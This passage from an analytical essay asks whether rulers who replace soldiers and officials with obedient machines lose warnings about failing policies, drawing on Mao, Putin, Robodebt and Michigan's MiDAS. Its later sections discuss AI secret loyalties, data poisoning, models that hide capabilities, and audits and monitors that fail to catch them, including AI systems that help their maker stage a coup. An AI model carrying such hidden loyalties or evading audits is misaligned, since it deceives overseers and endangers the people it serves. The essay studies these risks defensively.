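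A false report can be worse than none. China's leaders would have been better off with no harvest figures than with ones that persuaded them they could send farm workers to the furnaces. To the extent that soldiers and police tell rulers what they want to hear, replacing them with silent machines would remove misinformation. Such misinformation is most dangerous when the truth takes a long time to come out, as it does with a population's mood or an enemy's will to fight.

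However, a ruler can learn something even from enforcers who rarely object. Suppose his policy is as likely to be failing as working, and twenty commanders can each see which. Each commander has a one in ten chance of risking an objection if the policy is failing, and a one in a hundred chance of objecting out of spite or by mistake if it is working.

| Chance that each commander objects to a failing policy | Chance that at least one objects if it is failing | Chance that it is failing if nobody objects |
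|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 50% |
| None (silent machines) | 0% | 50% or more |

In the first row, most commanders keep quiet even when the policy is failing, yet the ruler learns a great deal, because even one objection is strong evidence of failure and general silence is reassuring. In the second row, fear has made commanders no more likely to object to a failing policy than to a working one, so the ruler learns nothing from either objections or silence. If the enforcers are machines that never object, their silence leaves the probability of failure at 50 per cent, where it started. It would be higher only if the ruler had other grounds for worry. The danger is that a ruler used to human soldiers will still find silence reassuring.

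The example assumes that commanders decide independently, but real officers watch one another. The example also suggests that how much a ruler loses by using machines depends on what he had before. Mao was already close to the second row by 1960, so he would have lost much less than Stalin would have in 1943.

### What Russian officials told Putin

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, everyone around Vladimir Putin knew what he thought of the country. In the summer of 2021 he had published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which gave his subordinates, in Prendergast's terms, a very good hint of his views.

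Greg Miller and Catherine Belton of the Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB, Russia's security service, had expected Ukraine's government to collapse quickly. It had told its agents in Kyiv to leave the city but hand over the keys to their flats, so that arriving Russian officers could stay there. Polling done for the service had suggested that many Ukrainians would resist. The officials Miller and Belton interviewed could not say whether the FSB had misread the country or had understood it but been unwilling to tell Putin.

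Three days before invading Ukraine, Putin questioned his senior officials on television about recognising two of the country's breakaway regions. When the head of foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, stumbled over his answer, Putin told him to speak plainly and waited, visibly impatient, until he said yes. A month into the war, the White House said that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about the army's performance because they were too afraid to tell him the truth. American officials had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody outside the Kremlin has seen all the reports Putin received. But the scene with Naryshkin suggests that Putin does not encourage candour, and it fits Egorov and Sonin's account of rulers who choose loyal lieutenants over able ones.

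Accurate warnings were publicly available to Putin. On 3 February 2022, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had worked on the General Staff, published an article mocking commentators who promised a quick victory. He wrote that nobody in Ukraine would greet the Russian army with flowers, and that a few hours of missile strikes would not defeat a large country. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, had already published an appeal for an officers' association that opposed the war and called on Putin to resign.

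Both men had left the service. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, later reported that many of the invading soldiers learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. Secrecy had kept them nearly as silent as machines, at least until the fighting began. Russia's experience supports both sides. Its human enforcers and spies gave their ruler poor warnings, so machines had less to take away. But it also shows the risk to a ruler when the only people who contradict him are retirees writing in newspapers.

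### The objections that nobody recorded

Peng and Xu are famous partly because their rulers punished them, so the famous cases are a biased sample. A commander who quietly talks his ruler out of a foolish order leaves no trial transcript, and often no document. The historian Wu Renhua noticed from footage of Xu's trial that the army had passed on the martial law orders by word of mouth. If the leadership had given way on 18 May, historians might never have heard of the meeting. Successful warnings are therefore probably more common than the famous cases suggest.

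Mistaken warnings also tend to be forgotten. Few people write books about generals who predicted a catastrophe that never came, so the objectors historians remember look wiser than objectors in general. This bias is in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which of the two is larger.

People can also mistake an official's caution for courage. In 1962 Peng Zhen, a senior party leader unrelated to the marshal, alarmed his colleagues with remarks about responsibility for the Leap. The essay in China Books Review describes how party insiders and later historians took the remarks as an attack on Mao, but it warns against hoping that such officials will break ranks. Real defiance at that level was very rare. The CIA judged that the clash at Lushan was the first open attack on Mao's leadership by a long-time comrade since 1935.

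Small corrections may matter more than such confrontations, and they are much harder to find. Mao published a lower grain figure in 1958 after Peng had doubted the higher ones, but nothing proves that Peng's doubts were the reason. The exchange is on record because Peng, in disgrace, wrote it down while defending himself against the charge that he had always opposed Mao. If he had still been a minister in good standing, he would have had little reason to mention it.

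## What happens when a wrong policy is enforced automatically?

Some governments have already removed the official who might object. In the Netherlands, software has issued speeding fines since the 1990s without anyone reviewing individual cases. In Australia and Michigan, automated systems enforced a mistaken rule against huge numbers of people before anyone stopped them. These are the closest real examples of silent machine enforcers, but the resemblance is limited because the systems followed fixed rules, took people's money instead of using force, and were run by governments that had to answer to voters and judges.

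### What disappears with the official

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) describe how computers changed large Dutch agencies. In what they call a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet the people they deal with and have considerable freedom in applying the rules. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials type answers into a form and mostly accept the decision the computer proposes. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles a case from start to finish, and a person looks at it only if the citizen complains.

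Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who caught a speeding driver decided whether a warning was enough. If he wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, a prosecutor considered the circumstances, and in stubborn cases so did a judge. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine. Then a new law and computer system replaced these decisions with automatic fines. Cameras photographed number plates, a central agency sent out the fines, and anyone driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit owed a fixed sum. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine, and at first the agency did not print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

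This hurt others as well as the driver. A prosecutor who heard about the same missing sign from several drivers could have asked someone to replace it, but a camera would only keep photographing cars.

But officials also acted on knowledge they should have ignored. In the old student-grants office, a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Software stopped officials from making such judgments. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research that found decisions followed the law much more closely when expert systems supported them fully. Most mistakes occurred where the software covered only part of the problem and officials relied on it too heavily.

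When software replaced officials' judgment, their discretion passed to the people who designed it. If a designer misreads a rule, the software applies that mistake to every case, not just the cases one clerk would have handled. The designers of the student-grants system built in a reading of a travel-expenses rule that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis were writing about offices that process thousands of similar cases, and they left open whether policing would change in the same way.

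### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* dates the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The scheme divided that sum evenly across the fortnights.

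Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits and correctly reports no income. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She owes nothing, but the department demands A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the scheme's 10 per cent penalty. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the royal commission on the scheme, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

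Before Robodebt, officers already used mismatches between tax and welfare records to pick out about 20,000 files a year, according to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the annual total, the department averaged that total and raised a debt. Its staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

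The department planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, which matched the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Politicians have given higher numbers of victims. A minister said 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023), and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gave more than 500,000. People who had not yet paid anything had nothing to get back, which may explain part of the gap. The number of refunds also does not show how many people owed nothing, because the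 government refunded payments on every debt based even partly on averaging.

In 2014, before Robodebt began, the Department of Human Services, which later ran the scheme, compared debts calculated by averaging with debts worked out manually. Just over 95 per cent of the averaged figures were different, according to a summary of the commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but the department knew from the start that averaging rarely gave the right answer.

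### What Australian officials said and heard

The first people to notice the problem were government lawyers, before a single letter had gone out. Others repeated the warning for years.

| When | Who raised the problem | What they reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services | Averaged debts might not be consistent with the law | Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to cabinet |
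| 2015 | Staff working on the pilot | About 60 per cent of recipients did not respond | A draft brief for the head of the department went no further |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | The process could not find all the information needed to calculate a debt | She took her concerns to her managers, and the scheme expanded |
| March 2017 | A member of the appeals tribunal | Averaging was too little evidence to establish a debt | The department did not appeal and did not stop averaging |
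| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, an outside law firm | The law did not permit averaging | The advice stayed in draft |

Taylor also wrote to the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, in early 2017, and the commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor was one of several public servants who gave similar evidence, The Canberra Times reported. Anonymous employees told the commission that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal, according to Johnson (2023). Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, adds that some who felt silenced left the public service, so the department lost people who might have kept objecting.

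Taylor's email and the legal advice date from the period itself, so they are not subject to hindsight. Some of these witnesses, speaking after the scandal, may have remembered themselves as more outspoken than they were.

Other officials hid the problem. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the cabinet submission. Another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, when he looked into the scheme in 2017. The anti-corruption commission concluded that the other four people the royal commission had referred to it, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

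### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Until August 2015, the agency let the software decide on its own that people had committed fraud. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, one of the software's formulas spread a worker's pay evenly over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March would therefore seem to be hiding wages. Robodebt's designers made nearly the same mistake less than two years later.

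When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from her wages or tax refunds. When a federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2019, it assumed the plaintiffs' account was true but did not rule on whether it was.

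The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from those 22 months, and Robert Charette reported its figures in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Software alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and 85 per cent of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of these were wrong. Altogether, about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent, were wrong. The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases. The state paid back about US$21 million.

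Claimants noticed first, some only when the state seized their tax refunds. Their lawyers saw the pattern, and in April 2015 several claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August and settled the case in 2017. State law now requires an employee to examine the facts before the agency finds anyone guilty of fraud. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

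There is much less evidence of what staff said in Michigan than in Australia. Michigan's agency reportedly cut about a third of its workforce around the time it introduced MiDAS, so fewer people were left to say anything.

### A missing speaker or a missing listener

Removing officials clearly let errors multiply. An Australian officer who rang a student's employer, as officers used to, would have learned that she earned nothing while on benefits. The officer didn't have to be brave or even curious, because checking was part of the job. Speed made matters worse. If a complaint takes three months to reach someone who acts on it, a wrong rule will affect 5,000 people at the old rate of 20,000 a year, and 260,000 at the new rate of 20,000 a week.

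The software's results also looked better than they were. The department announced that about 80 per cent of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called this a 20 per cent error rate. Both were using the wrong measure, because the 80 per cent included false debts produced by averaging when people did not reply. Michigan also treated a claimant's failure to reply as evidence against her.

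The Michigan figures can be used to estimate how much the absence of officials mattered. If the computer-only findings had been wrong as often as those involving staff, about 17,700 would have been false instead of about 34,200. On that assumption, human involvement would have prevented some 16,500 false findings, less than two-fifths of the total. This estimate is rough because the agency may have sent different kinds of cases to its staff, but it suggests that most of the damage came from faults that people working with the system did not correct.

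In Australia, the case for blaming automation is weaker still. Robodebt was largely manual in its first year, and officers were already using income averaging. After the outcry of early 2017, the minister in charge ordered a manual step before the department could raise any debt based on averaging. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff. Even with all these people involved, the scheme continued for more than two years.

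The cabinet is the nearest equivalent to a ruler here, and people, not the online system, kept it uninformed. When ministers approved the scheme in March 2015, that system did not yet exist. The submission to cabinet said that the way the department assessed income would not change, because officials under pressure to find savings had removed the awkward part, much as local officials in Hunan had supplied the harvest figures their superiors wanted. The commission also blamed Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet. He had earlier signed a document saying that the law would have to change, and he did not ask why the new version said otherwise.

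The Australian case therefore mostly supports the view that the problem was that nobody listened. The department ignored Taylor, so replacing her with a machine that never complained would have made little difference.

But automation did change what she could do about it. An officer in the old system who distrusted averaging could ring an employer and get the right answer without anyone's permission. Once the software made the decision, she could only complain, and the people who received the complaint could easily ignore it. Ministers had not learned anything from the old corrections either. Thousands of officers could have corrected averaging errors case by case for decades without anyone in cabinet learning that the method was unreliable.

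The royal commissioner evidently thought that frontline staff knew things their superiors needed to hear. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting them when designing new programmes, giving them better ways to send feedback, and making senior managers spend some time in frontline jobs. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions. These measures would help a government that wanted to know about problems, and the commissioner warned that their success would depend on the will of the government of the day.

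### Who would find the error under a dictator?

Everyone who exposed these failures needed some protection from the government they were criticising. Recipients told reporters about false debts, and their stories filled the Australian media in December 2016 and January 2017. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging gave inaccurate results. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, had already warned of the problem after hearing from distressed constituents. Less than four months after the full launch, the government had all the information it needed to stop.

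The scheme continued despite criticism. The minister used information about individual recipients who had criticized it in the media to discourage complaints, which the commission called an abuse of power. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman relied on what the two departments had told him and said the system reflected the requirements of the law. Ministers quoted the report for years. When a tribunal member ruled against averaging on appeal, the department corrected that person's debt but kept the rule. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them.

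The scheme ended only after two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued in the federal court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case, but its lawyers also persuaded it to ask the Solicitor-General for an opinion. He advised in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In November the government settled with Amato, the court declared that her averaged debt had no proper basis, and the minister announced that the department would stop relying on averaging alone. *Accountability and justice*, a report by the Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs, examined the withholding of information, and after a change of government the royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents.

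A ruler who had silenced the press and controlled the courts would have none of this help. He might keep an ombudsman, but officials misled even Australia's independent one. Bovens and Zouridis suggest citizen panels, hardship clauses for cases the rules did not foresee, and publication of the software's rules. A dictator could adopt all three, but people would use them only if they thought it safe to complain.

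A ruler might learn from a policy's finances that it is wrong. In Australia, it became clear that Robodebt would never bring in the savings its designers had promised, and a ruler can see such a shortfall without allowing anyone to criticise him. But a wrong policy can also make money for a while. In Michigan, the agency collected fines from people who had done nothing wrong, and its accounts would not have shown that the fines were mistakes.

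Capable AI enforcers might do better than either system. Software that could read a bank statement could detect that the student's wages had stopped in June and avoid the mistake without reporting it to anyone. But if the ruler had ordered it to use averages, a silent machine would do so without reporting the discrepancy. Victims would also find it harder to expose the error if the penalty were death or prison. Robodebt's victims could keep the letters, compare them, find a lawyer and eventually get their money back. If a machine patrol wrongly killed someone, the family could not undo the mistake, and under a ruler who punished complaint they might have no way to report it except by protesting in the streets.

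## Would obedient machines hide capture by an outsider?

The faulty software in Australia and Michigan at least served the governments that had bought it. A ruler also has to worry about outside compromise, in which someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, a rival or a supplier, controls or corrupts his enforcers. An outsider who wants to take over a human army has to approach many soldiers, any of whom may report him. With machines, he might only have to alter one model before the supplier copies it into all of them, and the machines might not report the change.

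### Recruits who report a plot

In June 1776, during the American War of Independence, a soldier in George Washington's personal guard named Thomas Hickey was in a New York jail on suspicion of passing counterfeit money. He told a fellow prisoner, Isaac Ketcham, that he and others would change sides when the British army arrived, and that eight of the guard were involved. According to Ketcham's evidence at the court martial, Hickey asked him to join them. Ketcham informed the New York authorities instead. Other witnesses described a gunsmith who had been paying recruits on behalf of the royal governor, William Tryon, then living on a ship in the harbour. The army hanged Hickey on 28 June.

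Ketcham was facing a counterfeiting charge himself and hoped the information would get him out of jail. Hickey's fellow conspirators in the guard had kept quiet, even though they had more reason to protect Washington. Any one recruit may therefore be unlikely to report a plot, but the risk to the plotters grows with each person they approach.

If each of *n* recruits independently has a chance *p* of reporting the plot, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 recruits with a 2 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

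This assumes that recruits decide independently whether to report a plot, but soldiers from the same regiment share grievances. Suppose that in half of all plots the recruits hate the ruler so much that none would report, while in the other half each recruit has a 4 per cent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 2 per cent, but large plots are much more likely to go unreported.

| People approached | Chance of exposure, independent recruits | Chance of exposure, shared grievances |
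|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

Plotters can also manage with fewer recruits. In the AXRP interview, Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book on coups. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting and announce that a coup is under way and that everyone present supports it, and nobody objects. Most of the commanders are not asked to join the coup beforehand, so they have no such request to report.

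A spy may not need to recruit anyone. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years before his arrest in 1994. He could betray other agents, but he could not have brought an American regiment over to the Russian side. If a ruler relied on machines instead of soldiers, one well-placed employee at the company that supplied them might be able to bring them over to a foreign power.

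### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* adds that the loyalty must be intentional and unknown to the system's operators, auditors and users. Such a machine could obey a ruler for years and look exactly like a loyal one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that whoever secretly controlled the machines would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official, a senior employee or a foreign power. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, give more attention to foreign intelligence services. In their 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives corrupt a coding system that writes much of America's software. This one act of tampering puts weaknesses into banks, weapons and power stations, and nobody finds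 out for nine months. They also suggest that an outsider could alter autonomous weapons to avoid firing at targets with a particular visual marking. A ruler might not notice the change until an invader arrived in marked vehicles.

Planting a secret loyalty currently takes much technical work, so *AI-Enabled Coups* describes it as very difficult to do in a prominent system without anyone noticing. The company's engineers, rather than the ruler's soldiers, are the ones who might expose the plot. If five engineers had to know and each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would be about 10 per cent, whether their work went into a hundred machines or a hundred thousand.

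But AI companies are automating their own research. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and no other person has to know. Each generation helps to design the next and passes the loyalty on, until one designs the software for an army's drones and tanks. The army may test what it buys thoroughly, but by then secretly loyal systems inside the company could have put a lot of effort into making sure that the weapons pass.

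Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* warns that a foreign hacker or a company employee could start the same process. It predicts that such attacks will become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

However, later training may erase a loyalty that an outsider has planted. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of someone who plants a loyalty nine months into a year of training. The loyalty has to survive three more months of legitimate training, and companies usually keep updating their models after release. The essay concludes that the attacker would also have to make the model resist attempts to change it.

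The ruler also wants his engineers to build machines whose loyalty lasts. If they can make loyalty that never drifts, an outsider with similar skills may be able to do so too, and could plant his own before the machines reach the ruler. If loyalty fades easily, the outsider's may disappear, but so may the ruler's. So even if engineered loyalty doesn't drift, that doesn't protect a ruler from machines that were loyal to somebody else from the start.

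### Nothing on this scale has happened yet

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) found no public case, as of 5 August 2026, in which someone planted a dormant instruction in many AI agents and later triggered it to cause widespread destruction. Researchers had demonstrated the separate steps, but Matsuoka warns against treating those demonstrations as evidence of an actual campaign.

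Smaller incidents show that outsiders can influence a model and that a model can favour one person without its users knowing. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone and with no access to the Chinese company DeepSeek, planted text in public code collections that the company used for training. The planted text let users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek's R1 model.

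In July 2025 users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it sometimes consulted Musk's stated views before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's ability to identify its maker. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the case to illustrate what undisclosed favouritism can look like, whether or not anyone planned it. The behaviour was easier to find because anybody could question Grok, whereas a ruler is unlikely to let the public test the machines that guard his palace.

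### How often audits find hidden behaviour

Earlier work cited in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, and that some training meant to remove it can hide it instead. Lamerton and Roger built small models that secretly favoured one politician and, in certain circumstances, encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on his behalf. The models did so in about 70 per cent of the test conversations meant to trigger this behaviour, but in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that lacked those circumstances.

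Lamerton and Roger then tried five scripted ways of exposing the models' loyalty through conversation. Auditors who did not know whom the models favoured never succeeded, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician's name, they succeeded in 0 to 17 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the method.

The auditors did better than those figures suggest, because each is a rate per attempt and they made 30 attempts with each method. When they questioned the three main models directly about the right politician, each gave three to five revealing answers, and one would have been enough to raise suspicion. But the same questions drew at most one revealing answer in another set of models, whose training data contained a much larger share of harmless material.

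Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor picked out harmful examples even when they made up a small part of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell. But a ruler who buys finished machines may never see the data.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a wider range of hidden behaviour. They built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 habits and not to admit it. One habit was subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden habit. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all the tools was 22.2 per cent.

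A ruler could repeat the audit. If every audit independently had a 35.5 per cent chance of success, five would find the problem 89 per cent of the time. But some habits are much harder to find. On one group of models, the basic investigator detected a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, five audits would find it about 28 per cent of the time. The five audits would also produce up to fifty guesses, and the ruler, unlike the researchers, would not already know which one was right.

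Accusing a loyal machine can be as troublesome as missing a disloyal one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were hiding how capable they were. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two and accused all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two of the five right, fewer than coin tosses would on average. A ruler who acted on a report like the first would disarm all his loyal machines and keep a disloyal one. However, the exercise tested for hidden ability, not loyalty, and five models are too few to establish an error rate.

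None of these tests settles how well audits would work against a real attack. The *AuditBench* investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable model would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than ones whose faults arose less directly, and hidden loyalties could also become more sophisticated.

### What a ruler can do to a machine but not to a colonel

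A ruler can come much closer to reading the minds of machines than those of his colonels, and he can copy the machines and rehearse the same crisis with them a thousand times. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* compares a closely monitored model to a human sleeper agent permanently connected to a brain scanner, with people and AI systems watching his thoughts. Engineers can log everything a machine does and deny it any private means of communication. The essay concedes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and that a superintelligent one might evade any monitoring.

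Auditors may also be able to guess who the outsider is. The essay estimates that developers should worry most about roughly 25 people, and about another 500 to 2,000 insiders at AI companies. At 30 questions per suspect, auditors would need 750 questions for 25 suspects and 60,000 for 2,000, which a machine could ask cheaply. Judging the answers takes more work. Lamerton and Roger had to check by hand the answers their automatic judge flagged, because some were false alarms.

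Some inspections look at a model's internal workings instead of its answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for hidden behaviour in open-weight models, whose makers publish the numbers that determine how the model responds. If a supplier gave a ruler the model itself, he could run a scanner like this on his own computers without further help.

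Inspecting a machine only at purchase would not be enough. Matsuoka notes that a clean model can acquire a dormant instruction later, for example from an add-on or from a memory that several agents share. He recommends limiting what each agent can do through controls outside the agent, and keeping backups where the agents can't reach them. A ruler can take these precautions without first determining whether a machine is loyal.

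The ruler could also buy from several suppliers, as *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret master, so they could check each other's work and flag discrepancies. This would work less well against ordinary drift, which might affect every company's models for the same reasons.

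However, more suppliers give outsiders more ways in. If each of three suppliers independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is rises to about 14 per cent. Davidson thought that secret loyalty in a tenth of the machines might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing during a confused crisis. Silent machines might well do nothing, and those still loyal to the ruler would not report that others had started obeying an outsider. The ruler could give up their silence and tell them to report one another, which would help unless the outsider had reached every machine.

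Mixing designs also protects the ruler less if the machines exchange messages. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented figures, in which a harmful instruction would die out within either of two types of agent alone. But the types also infect each other, so the number of infected agents grows by about 9 per cent each round. The spread dies out when Matsuoka cuts the links between agents and limits what they remember.

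### Depending on the inspectors

All of these precautions rely on someone to read the logs, choose the tests and interpret the results. An inspector working for the outsider can report that all is well, and a loyal one who lacks the skill to detect the capture may report the same in good faith. A ruler who fears plots is likely to choose his inspectors for loyalty, and Egorov and Sonin's model of frightened rulers suggests that he would have to accept less competence.

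A ruler may have very few AI suppliers to choose from. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that if one company moves far ahead of the others, it could become the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation able to vet its own products. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* relies on rival companies to check each other, but says one will more likely than not pull ahead. A ruler who built his own models would not depend on a foreign supplier, but he would still depend on his engineers.

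Using AI systems as inspectors does not remove the risk of capture. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that an attacker with access to training could compromise the monitor as well, and advises governments to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test. The attacker would then have to corrupt two suppliers, which is harder, but the ruler would still have to trust the second supplier to check the first. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main defences seriously underdeveloped, including secure computer systems, checks on training data, audits of finished models and monitoring during use.

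A ruler could regain the protection that large numbers of soldiers used to give him by hiring fifty human inspectors from rival agencies to examine the machines independently. If each inspector could detect tampering, an outsider would have to win over all fifty. With a 2 per cent chance of each inspector reporting the outsider, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 64 per cent. But inspectors who can have the machines taken out of service could also condemn loyal ones, or withhold their approval on the eve of a massacre, so the ruler would be giving fifty people some power to stop him.

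## Can surveillance and AI advisers replace the lost warnings?

Human inspectors could tell a ruler whether his machines still obeyed him, but not whether his grain policy was starving a province or his patrols had turned a friendly town against him. Soldiers used to learn some of this on the job. The third premise of the argument for silent machines is that the ruler could learn it in other ways, mainly by watching people through sensors and records and asking AI systems to interpret the results.

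### What sensors can see and soldiers miss

Soldiers' complaints were always patchy. The corporal at the roadblock saw guns moving along the river only if he happened to look, and his captain might never have passed on the report. Cameras on the riverbank would record every boat, and a ruler could compare the recordings with fuel sales, phone locations and bank transfers.

Sensors can also catch officials who lie. The economist Luis Martinez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated that dictatorships overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler could use the same images to check his own governors' reports. Mao might have trusted Hunan's harvest figures less if he could have seen the fields from above.

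The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that dictators' habit of gathering all information in one place had been a handicap, but that AI could make it a decisive advantage. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell strongly disagrees, partly because a frightened population gives a ruler poor information.

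But a ruler may be able to prevent protests while still letting people complain. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how Chinese censors target posts that could lead people to act together against the government, so that the internet can keep informing the central authorities. Under such a system, a citizen might be able to write that the local hospital takes bribes, but not to propose a march. The ruler would learn of the complaint without facing a protest, and the argument for silent machines depends on this being possible.

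### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI helps a ruler comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts to find facial-recognition systems bought by the police and other security agencies.

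The agencies bought more of these systems after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government below the province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the systems work, because the places with the most AI often had the most unrest to begin with.

Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how easily people can gather and police can move. They estimated how much unrest each prefecture's weather would produce when people were protesting elsewhere in the country. Then they checked whether the same weather produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. An extra standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, or by about half where the police had also bought surveillance cameras.

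AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments buying more technology. But the estimate is imprecise, and within its margin of error the true reduction for AI alone could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they are not claiming that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

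Beraja and colleagues measured whether people protested, but not whether the government learned what they were angry about. Workers in a factory town who have not been paid for six months may stay at home because cameras would identify anyone who marched. The ruler then loses the protest that would have alerted him to their unpaid wages. Beraja and colleagues also mention an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what only local officials know. AI that prevents protests would weaken that source of information.

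The study also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Desk officers can see which faces the software has matched, but they will not notice when shopkeepers stop greeting the police.

### Data from frightened people

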